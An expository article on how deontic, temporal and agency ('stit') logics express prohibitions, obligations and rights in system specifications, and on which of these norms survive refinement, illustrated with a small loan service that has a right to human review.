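# Deontic and modal logics for checking AI specifications through refinement

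## Specifications, refinement and the language of obligation

Refinement is a method of developing a system in steps. Developers begin with a specification, a short, abstract description of what the system may and must do, and replace it with increasingly detailed descriptions until one can run. At each step they prove that the new description respects the one before it. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Refinement and deontic logic are both relevant when a system has to follow norms as well as do its job. For example, a lender's software must not lend to people who are unlikely to repay, and a hospital's records system must let physicians read their patients' files. If developers write such norms as formulas beside the first specification, they can ask at every later step whether the norms still hold.

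Both subjects are older than today's AI systems. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) already counted modal, temporal and deontic logic among the successful ways of describing software agents. It defines verification as showing that an implemented system is correct with respect to its original specification. Developers can do this by deduction or by model checking, which determines whether a model of the system satisfies a given formula. Most of the theory assumes that somebody wrote down the system's steps. A model trained on data is a harder case, and no one has yet used refinement to prove that a large trained model satisfies a norm stated as a written principle. The literature consists of theorems, demonstrations on small cases and proposals.

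### A loan service and its three norms

In *Specification and Refinement of Access Control*, Méry and Merz (2007) specify a bank that grants loans, takes payments and keeps each client below a debt limit. They then add the rule that the bank must not approve a new loan if a risk function returns "high" for that client and amount. A smaller loan service is enough to introduce the main ideas. It keeps their rule and follows a single application through six states.

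| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Received | The application waits for an assessment | Received, LowRisk, HighRisk |
| LowRisk | The assessed risk is low or medium | Approved, Refused |
| HighRisk | The assessed risk is high | Refused |
| Approved | The applicant has the loan | Approved |
| Refused | The applicant has a refusal | Refused, Review |
| Review | A person looks at the case again | LowRisk, HighRisk |

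Three norms apply to it:

- *Prohibition:* the service must not grant a loan at high risk.
- *Obligation:* every application gets a decision.
- *Right:* a refused applicant can ask for a human review.

These norms have rough counterparts in European law. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, requires member states to ensure that lenders make credit available only where the creditworthiness assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the terms. A lender who rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay. Where the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer has a right to human intervention, including a review of the assessment and the decision. The match is inexact because the duty to inform begins with a rejection, so this article does not itself forbid a lender from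 leaving an application undecided, and because the right to a review also covers people the lender has not refused. The new rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026).

### Transition systems and the choices they leave open

A transition system is usually defined as a set of states, a relation → from each state to its possible successors, a set of initial states, and a labelling that gives the basic facts true in each state (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026, *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*). A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state steps to the next. The path's trace is the sequence of its states' labels, which is all an outside observer sees. In the loan service, the only initial state is Received, and each state's label is its own name. One trace begins Received, HighRisk, Refused, Review, LowRisk,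 Approved, and then repeats Approved for ever. Other authors record visible events (an application arrives, a letter goes out) instead of facts about states, but this makes little difference to the main ideas.

LowRisk has two successors, and the description doesn't specify which comes next. *Refining UML interactions with underspecification and nondeterminism* (Runde, Haugen and Stølen, 2007) distinguishes two meanings of this nondeterminism. In underspecification, the alternatives all serve the same purpose, and a correct implementation needs only one of them. In inherent nondeterminism, every alternative must remain possible in the finished system. The paper gives the example of a coin toss, where a development step that removed tails would be wrong even if it simplified the program. It also mentions security, where a system may rely on having several possible outcomes to hide its internal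 workings, and a developer who removes the uncertainty reveals them.

The loan service contains both kinds of choice. At LowRisk, the specification leaves the lender's credit rule open, and the developer will fill it in, perhaps with a threshold on income. At Refused, the specification guarantees the applicant a step to Review, which the applicant may take or not. Yet both choices have the same form in the table and in the transition relation. A plain transition system does not record who makes each choice, and this causes much of the difficulty with rights.

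### Refinement as trace inclusion and as simulation

The simplest definition of refinement compares sets of traces. An implementation *I* refines a specification *S* if every trace of *I* is also a trace of *S*:

traces(*I*) ⊆ traces(*S*).

If every trace of *S* has been proved to satisfy a requirement, then every trace of *I* satisfies it too, because the traces of *I* are among those of *S*. Nobody has to prove it again on the larger system. Inclusion is also transitive, so developers can work through several levels of description between specification and implementation. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (Attie, 2008) describes this practice, in which developers show that the traces of each level lie within those of the level above. They want to prove a property once, on an early description that is small enough to reason about, because the final program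 is often too large.

Comparing whole traces directly is awkward, because they are infinite and there are usually infinitely many of them. A simulation replaces the comparison with a check on single steps. For systems that label their states, a forward simulation from *I* to *S* is a relation *R* between the states of *I* and those of *S* such that:

1. related states have the same label;
2. *R* relates every initial state of *I* to some initial state of *S*;
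3. if *R* relates *i* to *s*, and *I* can step from *i* to *i′*, then *S* can step from *s* to some *s′* to which *R* relates *i′*.

A forward simulation implies trace inclusion, because for every path of *I* one can build a path of *S* with the same trace by starting at related initial states and applying the third condition repeatedly. Versions for practical use are less strict. In the one that Attie uses, the abstract system may match a visible step with the same step surrounded by internal ones, and may match an internal step with no step.

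Concrete states rarely have the same form as abstract ones, so the relation has to match concrete states to the abstract states they represent. *Perspicuity and Granularity in Refinement* (Boiten, 2011) gives the example of a queue that always returns its smallest element. The specification stores the elements in a bag, where order does not matter, and the implementation stores them in a sequence. The relation links each sequence to the bag of its items. Under this relation, an operation that sorts the sequence and removes its head refines the abstract operation that removes the smallest element.

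Trace inclusion does not guarantee that a forward simulation exists. For example, a specification might have two LowRisk states with the same label, one leading only to Approved and the other only to Refused, as if the lender had decided during the assessment. An implementation might have a single LowRisk state that leads to both. Their traces are the same, but a forward simulation would have to match the implementation's LowRisk with one of the specification's two before the decision is known, and either match fails on one of the two continuations. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) states more generally that forward simulations do not suffice to establish every refinement. Backward simulations, which match the steps that lead into a state, can handle cases like this one. *A theory of normed simulations* reports the same pattern for step refinements, a related technique that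 is sound but not complete for proving trace inclusion. Failing to find a simulation therefore does not prove that the refinement is wrong.

### The service that does nothing

Trace inclusion limits what an implementation may do but does not require it to do anything. Boiten notes that a system in which no operation is ever possible therefore counts as an acceptable trace refinement. A similar problem arises in the loan service if an implementation accepts the application and then stays in Received forever. Its only trace, Received repeated forever, is a trace of the specification, and a forward simulation exists as well. This implementation never grants a loan at high risk, but it also never grants or refuses any other loan.

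Progress therefore needs its own requirement, and the traditions of refinement differ on what it should be. Boiten sorts them by two conditions. Consistency means that the abstract operation allows whatever the concrete one does. Enabledness means that whenever a client can invoke an operation in the abstract system, the client can also invoke it in the concrete one. Trace refinement requires only consistency, while refinement relations based on failures, which also account for what a system can refuse to do, require both. The idle service fails under these relations because the specification offers an assessment in Received and the service does not.

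Enabledness can be too strict a condition, however. If approving and refusing are separate operations, both available at LowRisk, a developer who adds an income threshold breaks the condition by making one of them unavailable for each applicant, even though settling the credit rule was the developer's job. In effect, the condition requires every choice in the specification to remain available. Event-B, a formal method built around refinement, has a weaker optional rule: the concrete system may get stuck, with no event possible, only where the abstract system does. Boiten quotes Event-B's designer, Jean-Raymond Abrial, as finding full enabledness "sometimes too strong". But the idle service satisfies the weaker rule, because a system that keeps repeating a permitted waiting step never gets stuck.

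A third approach restricts the runs without changing the steps. Méry and Merz attach fairness conditions to events, which exclude runs where an event's condition stays true for ever but the event never happens. Attie marks some executions as live and requires every live trace of the implementation to be a live trace of the specification. An implementation cannot meet this requirement by marking no executions as live, since every finite execution must have a live continuation. If only traces that reach an assessment are live in the specification, the idle service fails the requirement, but the developer can still choose the credit rule.

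### Safety, liveness and branching properties

The idle service obeys the prohibition but violates the obligation, which suggests that the two norms differ in kind. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized the difference. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if all its executions are in the set.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every execution that violates the property has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. The prohibition is a safety property because once a record shows HighRisk followed by Approved, nothing later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. The obligation is a liveness property because however long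 an application has waited, a decision may still come. Adding a deadline turns the obligation into a safety property. "A decision within thirty steps" is violated once the thirty-first step arrives without a decision, whatever happens afterward.

Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property, in their sense, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that decreases with each step and cannot decrease forever.

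Temporal logic provides a notation for such requirements. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single traces with four main operators, and a system satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do. Computation tree logic (CTL) places a path quantifier before each temporal operator, either ∀ ("on every path from here") or ∃ ("on some path from here").

| Formula | Meaning | In the loan service |
|---|---|---|
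| X *p* | *p* holds in the next state | At HighRisk: X Refused |
| F *p* | *p* holds now or at some later point | F (Approved ∨ Refused): a decision comes |
| G *p* | *p* holds now and at every later point | G (HighRisk → X ¬Approved): no loan at high risk |
| *p* U *q* | *q* holds at some point, and *p* at every point before it | Received U (LowRisk ∨ HighRisk): the application waits until someone assesses it, and someone does |
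| ∃X *p* | some possible next state satisfies *p* | At Refused: ∃X Review |
| ∀G *p* | *p* holds everywhere on every path | ∀G (Refused → ∃X Review): a refused applicant can always ask for review |

The "until" formula illustrates the Alpern–Schneider theorem. Its safety part requires that only waiting precede the assessment, and its liveness part requires that the assessment happen.

The last formula in the table is a branching property because it concerns which continuations are available from a state. No set of traces can express it. To show this, we can split Refused into two states with the same label and let every refusal lead to either one. From the first, the applicant can go to Review. The second is final, so the service can only stay there. The new service has exactly the same traces as the old one, because in the old one, too, some refused applicants ask for review and others never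 do. An auditor with a complete log of every trace therefore could not tell the two services apart. Each service even simulates the other. But in the new one, some applicants who never reach a review had no way to ask for it.

Méry and Merz classify prohibitions as safety properties, obligations as liveness properties and rights as branching properties. They find that standard refinement preserves prohibitions and obligations but does not always preserve rights.

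### Obligation, permission and prohibition as logical operators

Temporal formulas state what a system does or can do. Deontic formulas state what ought to be the case, and they have a logic of their own. The basic system, standard deontic logic, goes back to Georg Henrik von Wright. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, present it with one primitive operator, O *p*, for "it is obligatory that *p*". The other two follow from it:

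- P *p*, "*p* is permitted", means ¬O ¬*p*: there is no obligation to avoid *p*.
- F *p*, "*p* is forbidden", means O ¬*p*.

The letter F unfortunately also stands for "eventually" in temporal logic. Formulas that need both can write the prohibition as O ¬*p*.

The system adds two axioms and a rule to propositional logic. The axiom O(*p* → *q*) → (O *p* → O *q*) means that if *p* → *q* and *p* are both obligatory, so is *q*. The axiom ¬O ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, means that nothing logically impossible is obligatory. By the rule, if *p* is a theorem, so is O *p*. It follows that O *p* and O ¬*p* never hold together, and that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

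The operators get their meaning from possible worlds. A model has a set of worlds, a record of which basic facts hold in each, and a relation *R* that links each world to its ideal alternatives, the worlds in which everything is as it should be. O *p* is true in a world if *p* is true in all of its ideal alternatives, and P *p* is true if *p* is true in at least one of them. The relation has to be serial, meaning that every world has at least one ideal alternative. In a world with none, every statement, including contradictions, would count as obligatory, because there would be no ideal alternative in which it was false.

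"O *p* implies *p*" is not valid, because seriality does not require a world to be among its own ideal alternatives. Suppose there are only two worlds, the actual world *w*, where an applicant has no decision, and *v*, where the applicant has one. Suppose also that *v* is the only ideal alternative of both worlds. Then the relation is serial and "it is obligatory that the applicant has a decision" is true in *w*, although the applicant has no decision there.

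Meyer and colleagues regard this gap as the reason to use deontic logic in specifications. A library wants its books back within three weeks but can't control its borrowers. If its system treated timely return as a hard constraint on its data, it could not represent an overdue book. A violable, or "soft", constraint lets the system record the violation and attach a consequence such as a fine, which is the simplest case of a norm about what to do after another norm is violated. The logic has well-known oddities, such as the inference from "you ought to post the letter" to "you ought to post it or burn it". Meyer and colleagues consider most of these harmless in specifications, since the stronger duty to post the letter remains in force, but they exclude norms that deal with violations from this judgment.

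Standard deontic logic does not connect the relation *R*, which leads to worlds that ought to be, with the arrows of a transition system, which lead to states that the system can reach. If *p* means that a high-risk loan is granted, a lender can write O ¬*p* and run software that grants such loans every day without any contradiction in the logic. To show that the software complies, someone checking it needs a separate proof about its traces.

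The operator P is even further from expressing the applicant's right to a review, because it expresses permission only in the weak sense, the absence of a prohibition. If no norm forbids refused applicants from asking for a review, P holds of their asking even when the service gives them no way to ask. The right requires that a step from Refused to Review exist, and stating this requires a formula such as ∀G (Refused → ∃X Review).

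## How norms are written as formulas about system behaviour

Standard deontic logic does not specify which worlds are ideal or whether a system can reach them. Checking software against a norm requires relating the norm to what the software does over time. Logicians have applied norms to whole traces, actions, single transitions and agents' choices, and the three loan norms take a different form in each case.

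The loan service as specified has no step from HighRisk to Approved, so it cannot break the prohibition. A faulty version with that step added is a better test, because it can break the prohibition by granting a high-risk loan and the obligation by waiting in Received for ever.

### Sorting traces with temporal formulas

The simplest method uses no deontic operators. The lender writes a temporal formula that is true of exactly the compliant traces, such as

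G (HighRisk → X ¬Approved) ∧ F (Approved ∨ Refused),

and counts every other trace as a violation. The faulty service has traces of both kinds, so it does not adhere to the norms.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that linear temporal logic might not suit real norms. His example is a fictional privacy act with three rules. Organisations must not collect personal information without a court order. Destroying illegally collected information before accessing it excuses the collection. Organisations must not collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information. Governatori used G to translate the prohibitions. Deontic logicians usually treat permission as the dual of obligation, and the dual of G is F, so he translated "permitted" as "eventually happens". An organisation that collects both kinds of information without a court order and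 then destroys the personal information satisfies all of his formulas, although it had no permission to collect the medical information.

In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) argue that the problem lies in the translation, not the logic, because being permitted to do something does not mean that one will do it. They wrote one formula for fully compliant traces, one for traces where the organisation makes up for every violation, and one for violating traces. Every trace satisfies exactly one of the three. The troublesome trace is violating, because the organisation collects medical information when it has no court order.

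Their reply works for norms that a single trace can violate. But it treats permission only as an exception to a prohibition, so that collecting the information with a court order is not a violation. This does not capture the applicant's right to a review, which is a branching property that no formula about single traces can express. For example, the formula G (Refused → F Review) would require every refused applicant to undergo a review.

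### Ideal traces at each point in time

Possible-worlds models can also include time by treating each world as a whole trace. The deontic relation then links a trace at time *t* to the traces that are ideal as seen from time *t*. O φ is true on a trace at time *t* if φ is true at time *t* on all those ideal traces. Temporal operators refer to other times on the same trace, while O refers to other traces at the same time, so changing the order of the operators can change what a formula means. *A State/Event Temporal Deontic Logic* (2006) examines formulas that nest temporal and deontic operators.

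G O *p* means that at every moment from now on, the duties then in force require *p*. O G *p* means that the duties in force now require *p* to hold at every moment from now on. Neither formula implies the other. Suppose the law now forbids a lender from ever granting high-risk loans, but parliament will repeal it next year. If *p* means that the lender grants no such loan, O G *p* is true today and G O *p* is false. Now suppose a regulator requires a person to supervise the loan service on its first day, and on every later day if the service breaks a rule on the first. Let *p* mean that a person supervises the service that day. If the service does break a rule on the first day, supervision is obligatory every day, so G O *p* is true on the first morning. O G *p* is false that morning, because in the ideal traces the service breaks no rule and the supervision stops.

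The three loan norms become O G (HighRisk → X ¬Approved), O F (Approved ∨ Refused) and G (Refused → P X Review). As in standard deontic logic, the first two can be true of a service that violates them, so showing adherence still requires a separate proof about the service's traces. The third formula, for the right to a review, is too weak because P X Review requires only that some ideal trace go on to Review, and nothing so far rules out a trace that the service cannot follow.

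*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) closes this gap by requiring every ideal alternative to share the actual trace's past. Every ideal alternative is then a continuation that is still possible, so P X Review can be true only where some possible continuation leads to Review.

According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Priya and Rao combined deontic and temporal operators to specify properties such as fairness and explainability. They evaluated the approach with automated theorem provers on loan-prediction systems and on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending.

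### Permissions and obligations on actions

Engineers can also attach permissions and obligations to actions, such as *approve*, *refuse* and *ask for review*. Fiadeiro and Maibaum (1991), in *Temporal Reasoning over Deontic Specifications*, connected this approach to temporal logic. They reason about a system's normative behaviours, which are those that follow the norms in its deontic specification. They derive safety properties from the permissions and liveness properties from the obligations.

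In a simple version of the idea, a trace of the loan service is normative if every action in it is permitted when it occurs and every obligatory action eventually occurs. The specification permits *approve* only in LowRisk, so every approval in a normative trace happens in LowRisk, which is a safety property. The specification also makes a decision obligatory once an application arrives, so a decision eventually follows every application in a normative trace, which is a liveness property.

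This account again includes only weak permission, so permitting *ask for review* in Refused does not guarantee that the applicant can ask. Like the plain temporal formulas, the notation can express the prohibition and the obligation but not the right.

The action-based style usefully separates what a system can do from what it should do. *Deontic Action Logics for Specification and Analysis of Fault-Tolerance* (Castro, 2009) uses ordinary logical operators to describe a system's basic behaviour and deontic predicates on actions to prescribe it. Such a specification can state both that the faulty loan service is able to approve at high risk and that the approval is a violation. Castro and Maibaum added temporal operators to such a logic to reason about fault-tolerant systems, which have to keep working after a fault.

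Norms on actions must also combine with sequences and choices, where small differences in a formula can change its meaning. Pace and Schneider, in *Challenges in the Specification of Full Contracts*, distinguish a prohibition on a sequence from a sequence of prohibitions. The lender wants to forbid the sequence "assess as high risk, then approve". If it instead forbids the high-risk assessment and then forbids the approval, the service violates the norm as soon as it makes a high-risk assessment.

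A similar difference arises with choice. An obligation to "approve or refuse" lets the service decide which to do. Pace and Schneider read a choice between an obligation to approve and an obligation to refuse as leaving the decision to whoever controls the contract, though they admit this reading is debatable. On that reading, the service could be sure of complying only by doing both.

### Forbidden transitions in Normative Temporal Logic

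Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *On the Logic of Normative Systems*, introduced Normative Temporal Logic (NTL), which attaches norms to single transitions. A norm set *n* is a set of transitions that the system ought not to take. Every state must keep at least one successor that *n* allows. A path complies with *n* if it uses no transition in *n*. NTL then replaces the ∀ and ∃ of computation tree logic with two operators, Oₙ and Pₙ:

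- Oₙ X φ is true in a state if φ is true in the next state on every compliant path from there.
- Oₙ (φ U ψ) is true in a state if every compliant path from there reaches a state where ψ is true, with φ true in every state before it.
- Pₙ X φ and Pₙ (φ U ψ) have the same conditions, with "some compliant path" in place of "every compliant path".

The other temporal operators can be defined from these. Pₙ F φ means Pₙ (⊤ U φ), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true, and Oₙ F φ means Oₙ (⊤ U φ). Oₙ G φ means ¬Pₙ F ¬φ. If *n* is empty, every path complies, so Oₙ is equivalent to ∀ and Pₙ to ∃. Because every state keeps an allowed successor, whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

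For the faulty loan service, let *n* contain only the step from HighRisk to Approved.

| Norm | Formula | In the faulty service |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Oₙ G (HighRisk → Oₙ X ¬Approved) | True |
| Obligation | Oₙ F (Approved ∨ Refused) | False, because waiting for ever complies with *n* |
| Right | Oₙ G (Refused → Pₙ X Review) | True |

NTL can express that a review is available. If a developer deletes the step from Refused to Review, the third formula becomes false, because Pₙ ranges only over paths that the system has. However, Pₙ does not distinguish rights from other options. Pₙ X Approved is true in LowRisk for the same reason, even though the applicant has no right to the loan.

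The obligation is harder to impose. If *n* included the step from Received back to itself, the second formula would be true, but the service could not wait even once. No set of forbidden steps can allow every finite wait and rule out the infinite one, because the infinite wait uses only steps that finite waits also use. If the model counts the waiting steps in separate states, *n* can impose a deadline by forbidding the step that exceeds the limit. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) gives the norm set its own states, so that what it forbids can change as the system runs. In the worst case, objectives written in computation tree logic require exponentially many of these states.

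The first formula in the table is true even though the faulty service can grant loans at high risk, because Oₙ excludes every path on which it does so. To check adherence, the lender has to compare the service's actual transitions with *n*, or replace Oₙ with ∀, which makes the formula false. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, addresses the related problem that some agents may not comply with the norms.

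Ågotnes and colleagues distinguish four model-checking problems, based on how the model is represented and whether the norms are specified. The model may be explicit, as a list of states and transitions, or symbolic, as a compact description. For example, thirty yes-or-no variables can describe about a billion states. The formula may come with an interpretation that specifies which transitions each named norm set forbids. If it doesn't, the task is to find out whether some choice of forbidden transitions makes the formula true, which amounts to designing the norms.

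In *A temporal logic of normative systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues (2009) show how the difficulty of model checking varies. With an explicit model and a given interpretation, the problem is P-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the input's size. With a symbolic model and no interpretation, it is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case.

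### What an agent sees to

Unlike the formulas so far, those of agency-based logics record who makes a choice. These logics are called "stit" logics, after the phrase "sees to it that". They model time as a tree of moments that branches toward the future, and a history is one complete branch. At each moment an agent chooses among several actions, and each action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. An agent sees to it that φ if φ is true on every history in the action it takes, so no accident or action by another agent could make φ false. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, chose such a logic for self-driving cars because it distinguishes what a car will do, what it can do, what it sees to and what it ought to do.

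The philosopher John Horty proposed a widely used definition of "ought" for these logics in 2001. Bartha's 2002 review of Horty's book, *Agency and Deontic Logic*, describes the example that motivates the definition. A person can stake $5 on a coin toss. Winning leaves $10, losing leaves nothing, and declining leaves the original $5. The best history is the one where the person bets and wins, so a logic of ideal worlds implies that it ought to be that the person bets. Most people would not conclude that the person ought to bet, because nobody can choose to win.

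A faulty loan service faces the same kind of decision in HighRisk. It has two actions, *approve* and *refuse*, and the applicant is a second agent, who would either repay a loan or default on it. If only the lender's money counts, the four histories might have these values:

| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse | 5 | 5 |

One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do and better in at least one case. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it. Under Horty's definition of the dominance ought, an agent ought to see to it that φ if every optimal action guarantees φ. This version assumes the agent has finitely many actions to choose from.

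In the table, neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal. The service has no obligation to approve, which is an improvement on the logic of ideal worlds. But it has no obligation to refuse either, so the prohibition does not hold. The lender has to build the prohibition into the values. Subtracting six points for granting a loan at high risk lowers the values in the first row to 4 and −6. Refusal then dominates approval, and the service ought to refuse.

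Bartha notes that Horty's framework could not represent probabilities. With the original values, the result is the same whether the applicant has a 1% or a 99% chance of defaulting, which is awkward for a norm about risk. Bartha also objects that each history has a single value for everyone, although the lender and the applicant may disagree about which outcome is better. Rong and Ding's models do not use values. At each stage they mark at least one of an agent's possible actions as allowed, so a lender could leave *approve* unmarked in HighRisk.

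Both approaches have a developed proof theory. Rong and Ding give a complete set of axioms and show that their logic is decidable, meaning an algorithm can determine whether any formula is valid. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives automated reasoning procedures for the dominance ought, which it describes as the most extensively studied concept of its kind.

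The obligation to decide causes a different problem. Suppose the service ought to see to it that a decision is eventually made. Assessing the application guarantees this, because a decision always follows an assessment. Waiting for a day does not, because the service might go on waiting. The duty can therefore hold only if waiting is not optimal, so a duty to decide at some point becomes a duty to assess now.

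A weaker formula would require only that the service not see to it that a decision never comes. The service could then wait forever without violating the norm, because no single day of waiting rules out a later decision. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider a similar pair of formulas for a rule against hitting the car ahead and suggest that a faster, lower-level controller could provide the lasting guarantee that the weaker formula lacks.

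The right to a review fits agency-based logic well. Let [*a*] φ mean that the applicant sees to it that φ, and let ◇ φ mean that φ is true on some history that is still possible. In the state Refused, ◇ [*a*] X Review means that the applicant can make sure that a review comes next. The formula is false if a step to Review exists but the lender decides who may take it.

Rong and Ding also formalize ideas from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who distinguished being free to do something from having the power to change someone's duties. They write a power as the ability to bring about a new duty at the next moment. In the loan service, the applicant has this power if asking for a review obliges the service to hold one.

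### Deadlines

Without a deadline, no finite record can show that the service has violated its obligation to decide. In *Meeting the Deadline*, Dignum, Broersen and colleagues study obligations to achieve a condition ρ before a condition δ becomes true, written O(ρ ≤ δ). For the loan service, ρ is a decision and δ might be "thirty days have passed". The obligation starts when the deadline becomes active, for example when someone signs a contract or, here, when the application arrives. Dignum and colleagues also use a special statement, Viol, to mark the moments when the agent is in violation.

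Their first definition is short. O(ρ ≤ δ) is true if, on every path from the present state, Viol is true whenever δ becomes true and the agent has not yet achieved ρ. In computation tree logic, with E ρ for "the agent sees to it that ρ", the condition is

¬∃ (¬E ρ U (δ ∧ ¬Viol)).

This definition has the unwanted consequence that an agent counts as obliged to achieve ρ in time whenever it is going to do so anyway, because the formula is then automatically true. A service that always decided within thirty days would be obliged to do so for that reason alone. The definition ensures that missing the deadline leads to a violation, but it also allows violations that don't come from missing the deadline.

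The repaired definition requires δ to occur eventually and Viol to be false until then. It also requires that, on each path, either the agent achieves ρ in time and Viol stays false from then on, or the agent fails to do so and Viol stays true from the deadline on.

This version ends the obligation when the deadline passes. That suits submitting a conference paper, since a late submission is useless, but not paying a traffic fine, which the driver still owes after the due date. A loan application is more like the fine, because the applicant still needs an answer on day thirty-one. The lender should therefore choose a definition that keeps the obligation in force after a violation, as the shorter one does.

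Whether an obligation is fulfilled can also depend on who achieves the result. Dignum and colleagues give the example of someone who has to write the introduction to a paper but doesn't, so an impatient co-author writes it. This does not fulfil the obligation under either of their definitions, because the agent itself has to bring about the result. For the loan service, the lender would have to say whether a decision that an employee makes by hand fulfils the software's obligation or only the company's.

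A norm can also become impossible to fulfil before its deadline. Pace and Schneider describe a law that requires people to submit one form on Monday and another on Tuesday, unless officials prevent them. John spends Monday at the beach, and the police arrest him as Tuesday begins. His lawyer argues that he is innocent because officials stopped him from submitting the second form. To avoid such puzzles, Pace and Schneider propose that a contract fail as soon as nobody can satisfy it any longer, which in John's case is Monday. If the loan service permanently deletes an application on day ten, the violation occurs on day ten under their rule. The repaired definition keeps Viol false until day thirty, so two correct monitoring programs could report different results for twenty days.

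Deadlines matter most for what Governatori calls achievement obligations, whose content must hold at least once while they are in force. An obligation to make a decision is an example. The content of a maintenance obligation must hold at every moment while it is in force. Prohibitions are usually maintenance obligations.

Even before a deadline, a duty can lapse from one moment to the next. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that, under the dominance ought, an agent can be obliged to make φ true at the next moment but have no obligation about φ when that moment arrives. This can happen if the agent has acted wrongly, because different actions may be optimal in the new situation. If the agent has acted optimally, the duty carries over, but only because the optimal action has already guaranteed φ. A service that wrongly waits on the first day may therefore lose its duty to decide on the second, unless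 the lender chooses values that renew it.

### What a refinement check has to compare

Suppose a developer replaces the small loan service with a detailed one that has a database, a credit model and letters to applicants. If temporal formulas determine which traces are compliant, the developer translates each trace of the detailed service back into the abstract states and shows that the result is compliant. The translation has to skip internal steps. Otherwise the formula HighRisk → X ¬Approved would be true of a service that finds a high risk, writes to its database and then grants the loan.

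With ideal traces, the developer must also say which traces of the detailed service are ideal and connect them to the specification's ideal traces. A developer who could freely choose the service's ideal traces could make every obligation true without changing the software.

Checking norms on actions requires matching abstract actions to concrete ones. If *approve* becomes "sign the contract" followed by "transfer the money", someone has to decide which of the two the service must not do when the risk is high. The check must then show that the concrete actions occur only where the specification permits them, and that every obligatory action still occurs eventually.

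In NTL, a detailed service preserves what Oₙ requires only if each of its compliant paths matches a compliant path of the specification. To preserve what Pₙ allows, each compliant path of the specification must also have a counterpart in the detailed service. A forward simulation from the detailed service to the specification establishes only the first condition, and only if it matches compliant steps with compliant steps.

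To check an agency-based norm, the developer has to compare each agent's available actions, what each action guarantees, and how the norms rank or mark them. Suppose that in HighRisk, with the original values, the developer splits *approve* into approval with a guarantor and approval without one. Approval without a guarantor keeps the values 10 and 0, and approval with one has the values 10 and 6, because the guarantor covers part of a default. Approval with a guarantor now dominates both other actions. The service previously had no obligation either way, but now it ought to approve the loan with a guarantor, even though its traces of abstract states are the same as before.

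## Why prohibitions and obligations survive refinement and rights may not

The approaches in the last section differ in what the developer compares when a detailed system replaces an abstract one. Méry and Merz reduce the comparison to a few formulas. They write each norm as a condition on the system's state, attached to an event, and use no deontic operators. This lets them prove which kinds of norm survive refinement for every system written in their style.

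### Events and fairness

An event system consists of variables, whose values make up its state, and events that change those values. Each event has a before-after predicate, a formula in which a plain name such as *due* stands for a value before the event and a primed name, *due′*, for the value afterwards. In the bank that Méry and Merz specify, clients repay loans in instalments but can also make extra payments. Leaving aside the variables that stay the same, the predicate for an extra payment of *amt* on loan *l* is

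*l* ∈ loans ∧ due′(*l*) = due(*l*) − *amt* ∧ extra′(*l*) = extra(*l*) + *amt*.

The first part is the event's guard, the condition under which it can happen. The rest gives its effect, which is to reduce the debt by *amt* and increase the running total of extra payments by the same amount. More generally, an event is feasible in a state if some new values of the variables satisfy its predicate.

A feasible event need not happen, so each event also has a fairness condition. If the condition stays true for ever in a run, the event must keep happening. For instalments, the condition is that the loan exists and money is still due. For new loans and extra payments it is "false", so the bank may go on for ever without either.

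Fairness is a requirement on the bank's software for events that the bank controls, but for instalments it is an assumption that clients keep paying, which no software can guarantee. The library has the same problem because it cannot control its borrowers.

### The three norms as conditions on events

Méry and Merz write *F* ⤳ *G*, read "*F* leads to *G*", to mean that whenever *F* holds, *G* holds at that moment or later. In this notation, each norm on an event becomes a formula to prove.

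| Norm on an event | What the developer has to prove | Example in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Whenever the event is feasible, the forbidding condition is false | No new loan if the risk is high |
| Right | Whenever the condition of the right is true, the event is feasible | An extra payment is possible if it keeps the total within the agreed limit |
| Strict obligation | condition ⤳ event | While money is due, an instalment eventually follows |
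| Weak obligation | condition ⤳ (event or the condition is false) | An instalment eventually follows, or nothing is due any more |

The bank as first specified violates the prohibition because it never checks the risk. Adding "the risk is low or medium" to the guard for new loans fixes this. Adding "the risk is low" would also work, but the bank would reject more applicants.

A prohibition sets an upper bound on when an event is feasible and a right sets a lower bound, but there can be a gap between them. For example, a client with a limit of 1,000 has a right to pay 1,000 extra. Under the guard, the bank can also accept 1,200 at its discretion, but this larger payment is permitted only in the weak sense.

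The word "permission" has referred to both of these bounds. *Events, permissions, and obligations ... and their refinement* (Merz, 2004) uses it for the lower bound, so a permitted event must be feasible. *Event Systems and Access Control* (Méry and Merz) uses it for an upper bound, so only a permitted event can be feasible. In the 2007 paper, Méry and Merz speak of prohibitions and rights instead, partly to avoid this confusion.

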